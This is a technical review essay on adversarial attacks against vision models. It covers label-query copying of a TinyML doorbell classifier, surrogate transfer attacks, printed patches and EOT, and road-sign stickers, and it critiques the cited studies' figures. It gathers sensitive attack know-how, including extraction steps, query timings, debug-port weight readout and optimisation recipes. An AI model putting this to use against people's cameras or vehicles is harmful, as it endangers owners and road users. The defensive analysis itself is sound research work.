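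Huckelberry and colleagues copied their targets with the procedure from *Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018). In the original experiments, the attacker sent about 3.4 million everyday photographs to a network built for some other task, such as recognising facial expressions. The attacker then trained a second network on the photographs and the labels the first network gave them, even when those labels made no sense. The copies reached at least 93.7% of the originals' performance without any pictures from the task itself, and at least 98.6% when some were added. The procedure also copied a Microsoft online service for recognising emotions.

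In the 2026 experiment, the attacker uses direct injection, reads only the final label and does not know the network's architecture or weights. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that a label carries less information than a set of scores, so copying a model from labels takes more queries. A label from a ten-class model carries at most 3.3 bits, and one from a person detector at most 1 bit.

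The surrogates were two much larger networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV1, already trained to classify ordinary photographs. Huckelberry and colleagues trained them for ten more passes on the device's outputs. A surrogate runs on the attacker's computer, so it doesn't have to fit on the chip.

All 50,000 queries in the 2026 experiment came from the target's training set. This is an important departure from the original Copycat procedure, in which Correia-Silva and colleagues never let the copier see the target's training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the attacker apparently sent all of them. Huckelberry and colleagues argue that someone attacking a doorbell could collect pictures from well-known public datasets. That is reasonable if the manufacturer trained on those datasets, but many manufacturers use private data.

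### How good the copies were

Agreement, or fidelity, is the share of test images on which the surrogate and the target give the same answer, right or wrong. These are the results for the int-8 targets:

| Task | Surrogate | Agreement | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 82.70% | 84.30% | 83.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV1 | 83.80% | 84.30% | 84.40% |
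| Visual Wake Words | ResNet-50 | 79.40% | 85.60% | 69.60% |
| Visual Wake Words | MobileNetV1 | 82.10% | 85.60% | 72.00% |

The surrogate's 83% agreement with the target on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that it learned anything specific to the target. The target is right 84.30% of the time, so a classifier that was always right would agree with it at that rate. The surrogate may only have learned to classify CIFAR-10, since most of the labels the attacker collected were probably correct. The attacker could have obtained correct labels without the target, because CIFAR-10's are public.

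The obvious control would be to train the same ResNet-50 on the published labels, without querying the device, and run the same attack. If that network fooled the chip equally well, the attacker would not have needed to query the device to attack the CIFAR-10 model. Correia-Silva and colleagues included a similar baseline, a network trained on original labels, but Huckelberry and colleagues report none.

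The surrogates for the person detector did copy their target. With two classes, the models agree when both are right or both are wrong. Let b be the share of images that both get right. For MobileNetV1, the share that both get wrong is then 1 − 0.856 − 0.720 + b, which gives

0.821 = 2b − 0.576, so b ≈ 0.699

Both models were therefore wrong on about 12.3% of the images, assuming all three percentages come from the same test set. The target was wrong on 14.4%, so the surrogate repeated about 85% of its mistakes. If the two models had made mistakes independently, the surrogate would have repeated only 28% of them. The surrogate also matched about 82% of the target's correct answers, so it copied the target about equally well whether the target was right or wrong.

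### A large fall and a small one

Huckelberry and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images per task, with the usual limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, PGD was the stronger of the two attacks and reduced the int-8 model's accuracy from 85.30% to 38.00%. On Visual Wake Words, FGSM reduced accuracy by 12.70 points, from 86.10% to 73.40%, while PGD reduced it by 10.40 points. This difference probably means little, because it amounts to 23 images out of 1,000 and PGD was slightly stronger on the float-32 version of the same detector.

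Huckelberry and colleagues offer two reasons why the person detector was harder to fool. First, a model with two classes has a single decision boundary, so an image must move farther to cross it and has no other neighbouring classes to cross into. Second, a two-class label gives the surrogate less information about the target.

The geometric reason is hard to accept, because Costa and Pinto reduced an int-8 person detector to 2.20% accuracy by changing each pixel value by only a step or two. They attacked a different network, but such small changes were clearly enough to cross its decision boundary. The difference is that Costa and Pinto computed the perturbations on the true float-32 parent, while Huckelberry and colleagues used a surrogate that was right only 72% of the time. Huckelberry and colleagues attribute this low accuracy to a query budget of half the training set. More queries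 might therefore have produced a stronger attack, but they did not test this.

Huckelberry and colleagues also argue that agreement of 82–84% is enough, because a perturbation that crosses the surrogate's boundary will probably cross a similar boundary in the target. The person detector is a counterexample, because its MobileNetV1 surrogate reached 82.10% agreement, almost the same as ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, yet the attack was far weaker. Agreement on ordinary images shows whether the two models place each image on the same side of the boundary, but not whether the boundary is closest in the same direction, which the attack depends on.

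### Half an hour, or an afternoon

The researchers timed 1,000 queries on each of their three boards and used the average to estimate how long all 50,000 would take. For CIFAR-10, the estimates are 3.4 hours on the slowest board, 1.8 hours on the middle one and 0.5 hours on the fastest. For the person detector, they are 2.2, 1.2 and 0.5 hours.

The fastest board takes 0.5 hours for both tasks because the camera interface, not the processor, limits its speed. At the camera's maximum of 30 frames a second, 50,000 frames take about 28 minutes. The slowest board is limited by its processor, which classifies only about four CIFAR-10 images a second.

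Huckelberry and colleagues compare these times with those for Square Attack, which needs one query per try. The L∞ version would take 67.8 hours on the slowest board for CIFAR-10, 20 times as long as the surrogate method. They give a ratio of 30.8 for the person detector, but that is the CIFAR-10 time for Square Attack divided by the Visual Wake Words time for the surrogate method. Their table lists 43.9 hours for Square Attack on the person detector and 2.2 for the surrogate method, which is also a factor of 20.

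That factor follows from the query counts. Square Attack's times correspond to a million queries, or 1,000 tries on each of 1,000 images, although the attack stops as soon as it succeeds. The surrogate takes 50,000 queries in total, however many images the attacker alters. An attacker with fewer than 50 images to alter would need fewer queries with Square Attack, if the device revealed its scores. Compared with a label-only attack that takes 5,000 queries per image, the surrogate would need fewer queries for more than ten images.

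The choice of query images has more effect on how long the attack takes. An attacker without suitable pictures could use the 3.4 million unrelated photographs from the original Copycat experiments. Sending all of them would take about 32 hours at 30 frames a second, or nearly ten days at the slowest board's CIFAR-10 speed, which is tedious but feasible for someone who owns the device.

### Does the attack exploit quantization?

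Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that their attack exploits "hardware-induced vulnerabilities rather than general model weaknesses" because it does better than the score-based attacks on int-8 but worse on float-32. The table shows how many percentage points each attack takes off CIFAR-10 accuracy. The figures for the five rival attacks come from Costa and Pinto's experiments.

| Attack | Output it needs | Fall on int-8 | Fall on float-32 |
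|---|---|---|---|
| PGD through a surrogate | label | 47.30 | 44.60 |
| FGSM through a surrogate | label | 35.30 | 33.70 |
| ZOO | scores | 0.00 | 63.60 |
| Square-L2 | scores | 19.70 | 41.00 |
| Square-L∞ | scores | 5.20 | 82.20 |
| Boundary | label | 81.00 | 80.60 |
| GeoDA | label | 74.50 | 77.30 |

The surrogate attack does almost the same damage to the int-8 and float-32 versions, which suggests that it exploits a weakness they share rather than one created by quantization. PGD loses only 2.70 points against the float-32 version, and on the person detector it was more effective against float-32 (12.10 points) than int-8 (10.40). Score-based attacks do much worse against the int-8 version because rounding causes gradient masking. The surrogate attack has a real advantage over them because it never follows the int-8 model's scores and so avoids the masking.

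Huckelberry and colleagues say their method works around quantization even in the float-32 model, which has none, and so does worse there than attacks that query the model directly. This is a reasonable explanation of why the method is a poor choice against a float-32 model whose scores are visible, but it is not evidence of a weakness specific to the chip.

The comparison is also uneven. Costa and Pinto tuned the rival attacks on the float-32 model, where the score-based ones beat the surrogate attack. The perturbations differed in size too. Square-L∞ could change a value by at most 0.015, about half the surrogate attack's limit, while Square-L2 made changes of up to 0.22, about seven times the surrogate attack's limit.

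The targets also differed. Huckelberry and colleagues write that Costa and Pinto used the same models, but the two papers give their designs different names, and their int-8 person detectors had accuracies of 86.10% and 91.00% before any attack. A fair test would run every attack on the same pair of networks with the same limit on the perturbation.

Boundary Attack and GeoDA also need only labels, and they did far more damage to the int-8 CIFAR-10 model than the surrogate attack did. Both failed completely on the Visual Wake Words person detector. Huckelberry and colleagues infer that the two attacks don't work on two-class decision boundaries and that a surrogate is the only effective option there. But both attacks also failed on the float-32 version of the detector, and Boundary Attack starts from an image that is already misclassified, so it can hardly fail once it has begun. Its success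 rate of zero suggests that it never found a starting image, which would be a fault in the set-up rather than a property of person detectors.

Some attacks do depend on quantization. In their 2024 survey, Huckelberry and colleagues describe backdoors that an attacker plants in a float-32 model during training and that stay dormant until the developer converts the model to integers. One would expect this pattern from a hardware-specific weakness, and the surrogate attack lacks it.

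### The sticker that nobody printed

The experiment tested only direct injection, but Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that an attacker who has copied a model once could then design the sticker or printed garment they use as motivating examples. They describe these as reusable, unlike digital attacks that need a new computation for every image.

The attacks in the experiment, FGSM and PGD, had to compute a separate perturbation for each of the 1,000 images, whereas a sticker is one fixed pattern that must work in images the attacker has never seen. Huckelberry and colleagues did not compute such a pattern, even in simulation, and did not test any physical object in front of a camera. A surrogate would certainly help someone design a sticker, but their results don't show how well the pattern would work. The person detector, which comes closest to the garment example, still classified 73.40%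 of images correctly when the perturbation reached it undistorted.

An attacker who can inject data directly in place of the camera's also has little reason to use adversarial examples. They could send the doorbell a photograph of an empty porch, which the network would correctly classify as having nobody in it. Making a perturbation too small to see matters only if a person or another system also checks the image. The copied model is therefore mainly useful for later attacks on devices the attacker cannot access directly, and for a camera these must be physical attacks.

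### What holding the device is worth

The 2024 survey lists the need for physical access as an obstacle to copying a model. Anyone can query an online classifier through its public interface, but to query a doorbell, an attacker must get hold of one and control the data passing from its sensor to its chip. Many small devices send their results to a server, and if the device encrypts them, the attacker must also break into the server to learn the labels. Encryption does not hide the result if the doorbell switches on a lamp, because the attacker can see the lamp.

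Once the attacker has the device, however, the attacker has most of the advantages. An online service can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious patterns in them. According to the survey, a microcontroller may lack the computing power to monitor its queries, and limiting how often it classifies could make it less useful to its owner. A camera that watches a door all day has to accept 30 frames a second, so 50,000 queries look like about half an hour of normal operation.

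The attacker doesn't need the victim's device either, because they can buy the same product, copy its model at home and use the copy to attack every unit that runs the same network. Huckelberry and colleagues add in *Breaking TinyML* that many embedded devices are difficult or impossible to update, so one copy could stay useful for years. The attack requires one device, some hours of querying and an ordinary computer to train the surrogate model.

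The survey also suggests that small models are easier to copy because an attacker has fewer designs to guess from. TensorFlow Lite Micro supports about 130 operations, against more than 1,400 in the full TensorFlow library, and many developers start from the same few published networks. This was speculation in 2024, when the survey identified only one experiment on copying TinyML models, covering a vision model and a gesture recogniser. The later CIFAR-10 results suggest that guessing the design correctly hardly matters. The target belonged to the ResNet family, yet a MobileNetV1 copy agreed with it slightly more often than a ResNet-50 copy did.

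Physical access may make the queries unnecessary. The survey cites work by Vasile and colleagues, who extracted the memory of three Amazon products and of several devices from Google, LG, Samsung and Asus, through debugging connections or directly from the storage chips. If a microcontroller has an open debugging port, an attacker could read the int-8 weights, convert them back to floating-point numbers and compute slopes on a nearly exact copy, instead of on a surrogate that disagrees with the target on one image in six. The survey rates reading out the memory as less complex than copying a model by queries and gives it a higher severity score, 4.6 against 4.2. Training a surrogate is therefore mainly useful against devices whose debugging port is locked.

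## How distance, angle, background and sensor noise weaken a printed pattern

An attacker who has copied a model, or read its weights out of the chip, can compute perturbations on their own computer. To use one against another person's device, the attacker has to print it and put it in view of the device's camera. The experiments that measured how well printed patterns still work when photographed used networks too large for a microcontroller and images from phones, webcams or photographers' cameras, so their results apply only partly to a doorbell camera.

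### From the printer to the buffer

A screen makes colours from red, green and blue light, and a printer's inks can't reproduce all of them. The most saturated parts of a pattern therefore shift towards the nearest colours the inks can make. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which used an ordinary printer rather than a photo-grade one, calls printing distortion the major obstacle. But an attacker can measure a printer's errors in advance and avoid the colours it prints inaccurately.

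Each spot of a printed pattern reflects a fixed share of the light that falls on it. If the light halves, the difference in brightness between two neighbouring spots halves too, for example from eight levels to four. Automatic exposure can restore the difference by collecting light for longer, but too long an exposure blurs anything that moves and pushes bright areas to the maximum pixel value of 255, where any pattern disappears.

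Distance shrinks the pattern in the image, and an oblique view squeezes it in one direction. At 60° from straight on, a sign appears half as wide, because cos 60° = 0.5. Both changes move the pattern onto different pixels from the ones the attacker planned for. The background fills the rest of the frame and also influences the network's output.

Inside the camera, the lens spreads each point of light over its neighbours, which blends dark spots with the bright ones next to them. The sensor adds noise, a random error that changes from frame to frame. If the sensor has more pixels than the network's input, the firmware shrinks the picture by averaging or skipping pixels. Rounding to 8 bits removes most of the remaining pattern wherever it is weaker than half a rounding step.

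Ink and light affect the pattern in the same way whichever camera records it. The other steps generally weaken it more when the camera is cheap and has few pixels. The pattern covers fewer pixels at any given distance and angle, the simple lens blurs it more, and the small sensor collects less light, which means more noise or a longer exposure.

### Counting pixels

Suppose a camera has a horizontal field of view θ and delivers an image W pixels wide. At distance d, the image covers a strip of the scene 2 · d · tan(θ/2) wide, so an object of width s spans

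pixels = W · s / (2 · d · tan(θ/2))

With 96-pixel images, the size used in Visual Wake Words, and an assumed 60° field of view, this is about 83 · s / d.

| Distance | One pixel covers | 75 cm sign | 10 cm sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.2 cm | 62 pixels | 8.3 pixels |
| 3 m | 3.6 cm | 21 pixels | 2.8 pixels |
| 10 m | 12 cm | 6 pixels | 0.8 pixels |

Distance weakens fine patterns most, because each camera pixel averages many printed cells. For example, an attacker might print a perturbation of 224 by 224 cells across the whole sign, with each cell 3.3 mm wide and eight steps lighter or darker than the original. At 3 m, one pixel averages about 116 cells. If light and dark cells are arranged at random, most of them cancel and the typical change is 8/√116, or 0.74 of a step. At 10 m, a pixel averages about 1,290 cells, and the typical change is 0.22 of a step, which rounding removes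 in most pixels. Neighbouring cells in a real perturbation may be partly correlated, in which case less of the change would cancel.

This averaging does not weaken a patch of a single colour if the patch is larger than a pixel. At 3 m, the 10 cm sticker has room for about eight such patches. At 10 m, the whole sticker fills at most 69% of one pixel. A black sticker on a white surface would lower that pixel's brightness from 200 to about 62, so it could still darken the image but not show a pattern.

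Movement also blurs detail. Someone walking past at 1.4 m per second covers 4.7 cm during a 1/30-second exposure. At a distance of 3 m, that smears a pattern on their clothing over 1.3 pixels.

The classifier loses the same detail when it tries to recognise the sign. A stop sign six pixels wide has no legible lettering, and a small network may miss it with or without a sticker. Distance therefore protects the device only if the pattern fails within the range where the device normally recognises signs. Low resolution removes the fine perturbations of FGSM and PGD first, but coarse blocks of colour survive down to about the same resolution as the sign's shape.

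### Photographed printouts

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran the first systematic test of whether small perturbations still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light. Codes in the corners of each page let software straighten the photograph and crop every picture back to its original size. The cropped pictures then went to Inception v3, a large classifier for everyday photographs. The test therefore kept the effects of ink, light, blur and noise but removed most of the effects of distance and angle.

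They compared FGSM with two attacks that take many small steps. The basic iterative method repeats FGSM one brightness step at a time, and the least-likely-class method steers the picture towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. To measure how much printing and photographing weakened each attack, they took the pictures that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly when altered. The destruction rate is the share of these whose altered versions were classified correctly after being printed and photographed. Each row of the table comes from 102 randomly chosen pictures.

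| Attack | Limit ε, in pixel steps | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| FGSM | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% |
| Least-likely class | 2 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% |

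Of the three attacks, FGSM was the least effective on the digital images but the most effective after they were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. The samples are small, and FGSM's destruction rate of 12.5% at ε = 16 represents about six pictures out of 50. But the order of the three attacks was the same at all four values of ε tested (2, 4, 8 and 16).

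They also let the attacker choose pictures, using only those that the network misclassified from the digital file with at least 80% confidence. FGSM's destruction rate at ε = 16 fell to 5.1%, but the basic iterative method's rose to 60.0%. An attacker who chooses the iterative perturbations that fool the network most confidently on a computer may therefore make the printed attack less effective.

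To separate the causes, Kurakin and colleagues applied one artificial change at a time to 1,000 pictures. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successful FGSM and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression were much more destructive, undoing up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks. A cheap camera adds more blur and noise, so the same printouts would probably have fooled the model less often if photographed with one.

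*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* repeats the printout test with six pictures and a newer phone. Its attack computes the loss on the network's output for a photograph of the printout, then uses the straight-through estimator to pass the gradient back to the image file as if printing and photographing had changed nothing. This lets the attacker correct for a particular printer and camera. With limits between 2 and 16 steps, the attack reduced accuracy to zero in many cases, using 113 printouts. Faint perturbations can therefore survive on paper, although these were carefully tuned.

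### Stop signs at half a metre and a metre and a half

An attacker whose target is a moving car can't rely on software to straighten and crop every photograph. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that changes in distance and angle would make printed perturbations mostly harmless. They attacked YOLO, which finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each. They altered their own photographs of stop signs using FGSM, its iterative form and L-BFGS, a slower search for a small change that works. Then they printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a webcam from two distances. They used far larger changes than usual, up to 51 steps of brightness for FGSM, to give the attacks a better chance.

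They computed perturbations for 100 signs on YOLO itself and for 30 signs on a traffic-sign classifier. The table shows how often YOLO detected the printed signs.

| Pattern on the sign | Computed on YOLO: 0.5 m | 1.5 m | Computed on the classifier: 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 28% | 67% | 30% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% | 47% | 7% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 40% | 20% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 67% | 34% |

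At 0.5 m, the iterative perturbation computed on YOLO cut detection from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 m, it made almost no difference, which is the main evidence for Lu and colleagues' argument. But YOLO already missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so there were far fewer detections for the attack to prevent.

By contrast, the FGSM perturbations computed on the classifier worked better from farther away, where they cut detection from 30% to 7%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the patterns being coarser and so easier to pick up at a distance. With 30 signs, the difference is only about nine detections versus two, but it agrees with the pixel calculation. A coarse pattern may therefore work best from farther away, even though distance makes fine ones ineffective.

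The background also had a large effect. YOLO detected only 11% of the unaltered signs in tightly cropped image files, but 65% when the same crops were on paper half a metre from the camera, with a room behind them. A digital test on cropped signs can therefore give misleading results for both the detector and the attack.

Lu and colleagues then fixed posters over a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with the webcam on the windscreen, recording two frames a second. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. They doubt that the perturbation caused the error. In a separate test at about 20 cm, an altered sign was mistaken for a toilet in two frames, from one angle. Lu and colleagues concluded that a majority vote over recent frames could protect a car.

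A vote helps only if the attack fails in most frames, and Lu and colleagues had not designed their patterns to work from more than one view. They also acknowledged that much of their attack on YOLO was directed at outputs unrelated to the sign. They ended by asking whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. Later that year, three of the four reported making physical objects that fooled YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, but only with large perturbations (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

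### One pattern for many views

The general answer came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. An ordinary attack looks for a pattern that works on one exact image. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for a pattern that works on average over a whole range of simulated photographs. Let T be that range and t one random draw from it, such as a rotation combined with a change of lighting and some noise. If x is the original, x′ the altered version and y* the class the attacker wants, EOT solves

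maximise over x′: E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

E is the average over random draws of t. The first term rewards a high probability for the chosen class, and the second penalises visible change. The distance d compares the two simulated photographs in a colour space where equal distances look roughly equal to people, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In practice, the attacker proceeds as follows:

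1. Draw a batch of random transformations and apply each to the current pattern.
2. Run each simulated photograph through the network and trace the slope back through the transformation to the pattern.
3. Average the slopes, and change the pattern a little in the direction that helps most on average.
4. Repeat with new random draws.

The second step requires a transformation with a known slope. For a solid object, Athalye and colleagues used a simple rendering in which each pixel is a weighted sum of points on the object's painted surface, plus a constant. Rendering is then t(x) = M·x + b, with a new M and b for every pose, and its slope is easy to calculate. They used batches of 40 poses.

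They tested the method on Inception v3, which Kurakin and colleagues had also attacked. In simulation, the network assigned flat images to the attacker's chosen class in 96.4% of random views. They then had two objects 3D-printed in colour, a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, and photographed each one 100 times from many sides. The network classified unaltered prints correctly every time.

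| Printed object | Chosen wrong class | Another wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

A majority vote over frames would not help against these objects. The attack also did not need an accurate model of the printer or the room. Athalye and colleagues found significant colour errors that varied from print to print, so they included random colour shifts in T. They also let the brightness vary between half and double and added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 25 steps in pixel value.

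The turtle is strong evidence against the objection about angle but weaker evidence against the objection about distance. The simulated views included every rotation, but the camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. Distance varied by a factor of 3 in Lu and colleagues' printed test, and it varies by slightly more when a car approaches a sign from 10 m to 3 m. Distance remained a problem for later attacks. *The Vanishing-Truth Patch*, a study of patches against aerial surveillance, describes uneven success across object sizes as a fundamental limitation of existing methods.

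### What robustness costs

Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally needs a larger perturbation to work across a wider range of conditions. A pattern that must withstand only rotations of up to 30° can be fainter than one that must also withstand shifts and changes of size. The average change per pixel in their colour space was about 100 times as large for simulated solid objects as for flat images, yet attacks on the solid objects succeeded less often (83.4% of views against 96.4%).

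A linear model of the classifier explains why. A change that raises the wrong class's score in one view may lower it in another, so a pattern for several views must be a compromise. If the slopes in K different views were unrelated, a pattern that follows their sum would shift the score in each view only 1/√K as far as a pattern of the same size made for that view alone. The attacker would need a change twice as large for four such views, and more than six times as large for 40. Real views resemble each other, so the increase is smaller, but it grows with every condition the attacker adds. In the extreme case, if the transformation replaced every pixel with a random value, no pattern could work.

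Many of the changes Athalye and colleagues made to their objects are noticeable, and Lu and colleagues needed large changes to fool their detectors. An attacker who expects varied distances and a poor camera is therefore likely to use a bold patch rather than try to hide the change, as in the experiments with road-sign stickers and with patches flown in front of a nano-drone.

### Paper on a car roof

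Patches that hide cars from an overhead camera make it possible to compare the digital and physical results for the same design. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked YOLOv3, a later version of YOLO, after training it on overhead pictures of cars. They compared a rectangle on the roof with three strips laid on the ground around the car. For a patch P, they minimised

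L(P) = highest objectness + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P)

Objectness is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. The other two terms prepare the patch for printing. NPS, the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel p is from the nearest colour c that a printer can produce, and TV, total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels:

NPS(P) = Σ min over c of ‖p − c‖

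TV(P) = Σ √((pᵤ,ᵥ − pᵤ₊₁,ᵥ)² + (pᵤ,ᵥ − pᵤ,ᵥ₊₁)²)

During the search, Woo and Lee also varied the size, rotation, brightness and contrast of the patch at random, as in EOT. The table gives their digital results, with the patches pasted into image files. Mean average precision is a score that drops when a detector misses cars or reports cars that aren't there.

| Patch | Mean average precision | Average fall in objectness |
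|---|---|---|
| None | 56.22% | – |
| Optimised, on the roof | 5.98% | 72.59% |
| Random pattern, on the roof | 20.01% | 29.06% |
| Optimised, around the car | 7.46% | 85.51% |
| Random pattern, around the car | 27.28% | 20.65% |

Woo and Lee call the strips the most effective placement in the digital test, which is true for objectness, but precision was slightly lower with the roof patch. A random pattern on the roof, used as a control, accounts for 36 of the 50 points of precision lost, which contradicts their claim that the loss comes mainly from the optimised patterns. Covering part of a car with something unusual already hides it fairly well from this detector.

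The smoothness term, which makes the pattern coarser, also strengthened the attack in tests without printing. In one series of tests on the strips, objectness fell by 33.18% when Woo and Lee left the term out and by 80.79% when they gave it a weight of 1. At a weight of 40, which made the strips almost uniform in colour, it fell by 47.19%. Each strip was designed to be 400 pixels long, but the detector's input is only 256 pixels wide, so the finest detail could not have reached the network.

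The physical results in Woo and Lee's paper appear to come from an earlier study, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* by Du, Chen and colleagues (2021). All eleven values and both frame totals match, and Woo and Lee cite the study in the caption of their table. Du and colleagues printed the same two designs on coated paper, using a sheet of about 119 by 84 cm for the roof and strips of 320 by 20 cm for the ground. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m. They then divided the average objectness with the patch by the average without it, so a ratio of 0.25 means that objectness fell by 75%.

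| Side street, parked in sunlight | Fall in the digital test | Printed, grey car | Printed, white car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof patch | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| Strips around the car | 81% | 57% | 25% |

The digital column comes from Du and colleagues' own test, so both the digital and the printed results are for their patches. The roof patch was not measurably less effective when printed, while the strips did better than the roof patch digitally but clearly worse in print. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint weaken the strips because they depend on their exact position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch stays aligned with it. The strips are also much narrower, so blur may have weakened them more.

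In the car park, the roof patch did even better in the digital test, with a fall of 88%. When printed, it produced a fall of 79% for a blue car in the shade, 49% for a grey one in the sun and 25% for a white one in the sun. The cars, lighting, height and camera all differed between these tests and those in the side street, so it's impossible to tell which of them caused the difference in results. Du and colleagues also printed only optimised patches, with no random pattern for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the physical effect came from the pattern and how much from having a large sheet of paper on the roof.

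These experiments used high-quality cameras. At 40 m, with the 96-pixel camera from the earlier calculation, the roof sheet would cover about 2.5 by 1.7 pixels, and the strips would be less than half a pixel wide. The sheet could still change the colour of a few pixels, but hardly any of its optimised pattern would remain.

A brief search found no published test of a printed pattern against a microcontroller camera board such as the OpenMV or the ESP32-CAM. A board, a printer and a tape measure would be enough to run one cheaply. An informative test would have to show the camera an unaltered object, the optimised pattern and a random pattern of the same size at every distance, because both the classifier and the attack get worse as the object moves away.

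## Stickers on road signs, from laboratory tests to cars on sale

The best-known physical attack consists of a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used them to make a small neural network classify the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Other researchers soon disputed whether the sign would fool the kind of software that cars use. A later group tried similar attacks on four cars sold in the United States, and most of the attacks failed.

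### A pattern confined to the sign

Eykholt and colleagues call their method Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). It searches for a single perturbation that works in many different photographs of the sign:

minimise over δ: λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS(M · δ) + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*) ]

The mask M is a grid with ones where the attacker may change the picture and zeros elsewhere. It keeps the perturbation on the sign, since an attacker can't control the background, and it can give the stickers the shape of ordinary graffiti. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and λ sets that term's weight. The second is a non-printability score like the one for the car-roof patches. The third averages J, the loss for the attacker's target class y*, over photographs xᵢ of the sign. Tᵢ turns and shifts the perturbation to match the sign in each photograph.

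The averaging resembles expectation over transformation, but many of the views are real photographs. Eykholt and colleagues photographed signs from different distances and angles and in different light, and added only some of the variation by computer. They argue that simulated views alone can miss physical effects.

To decide where the stickers should go, the researchers first let the perturbation cover the whole sign and penalised the sum of the absolute changes. This penalty removes changes that have little effect and leaves those in the most vulnerable areas. They then placed sticker-shaped masks over these areas and recomputed the perturbation.

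Eykholt and colleagues made white-box attacks on two of their own classifiers. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, distinguishes 17 American signs and was 91% accurate on its test set. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with American stop signs in place of German stop signs, and was 95.7% accurate. Both take 32 by 32 pixel images, the same size as those in CIFAR-10. LISA-CNN is therefore much closer than Inception v3 or YOLO to what a microcontroller can hold, though the researchers did not test a quantized version.

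The camera is a bigger difference. The researchers filmed with a phone and cropped the picture to the sign before shrinking it, so even a distant sign filled the network's input. With the 96-pixel camera from the earlier calculation, a 76 cm stop sign must be about 2 m away to appear 32 pixels wide. At 12 m, the farthest distance they tested with a stationary camera, it would be about five pixels wide.

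### Fifteen photographs and a drive

In the stationary test, Eykholt and colleagues photographed each sign from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 m away and up to 60° off centre. An attack succeeded if the network assigned the altered sign to the attacker's chosen class and classified an unaltered sign correctly from the same position. They tried a full-size stop-sign poster with a subtle pattern, stickers that looked like graffiti, and stickers in an abstract design. The table shows how many photographs each network classified as the chosen speed limit, 45 for LISA-CNN and 80 for GTSRB-CNN.

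| Distance | Photographs | Poster, LISA-CNN | Graffiti, LISA-CNN | Abstract design, LISA-CNN | Abstract design, GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 m | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4.6–12 m | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| All | 15 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 12 |

The graffiti stickers worked in every photograph taken from 4.6 m or farther but in only one of the five taken from 1.5 m, where they failed even from straight ahead. The abstract design worked at every distance on LISA-CNN, but the network's average confidence in the wrong answer rose from 47% at 1.5 m to 72% at 4.6 m and beyond. Coarse patterns again worked better from farther away, though part of the difference may come from the angle, because Eykholt and colleagues tested the widest angles only at 1.5 m.

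In the drive-by test, the researchers fixed a phone to a car, started about 76 m from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame. The poster fooled LISA-CNN in all of these. The abstract design fooled LISA-CNN in 84.8% of frames and GTSRB-CNN in 87.5%. A majority vote over frames would not have corrected any of these errors.

Huckelberry and colleagues write in their 2024 survey that altered signs made a network err "with up to 100% confidence". This misreports the original work, in which 100% was the share of images misclassified in the stationary test (15 out of 15). LISA-CNN's average confidence in the wrong class was about 81% for the poster and 62% for the abstract design, though individual confidence values reached 99% on GTSRB-CNN.

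The survey also takes its list of obstacles to physical attacks, such as distance, angle, background and imperfect sensors, from this work. Eykholt and colleagues describe these obstacles but report overcoming them, and conclude that defenders should not rely on physical noise for protection. In a poster about the work, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors*, they ask whether such obstacles are a reliable defence and answer "No". One obstacle on the survey's list, the variety of model architectures, remained. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to both networks and left attacks on unknown models as an open question.

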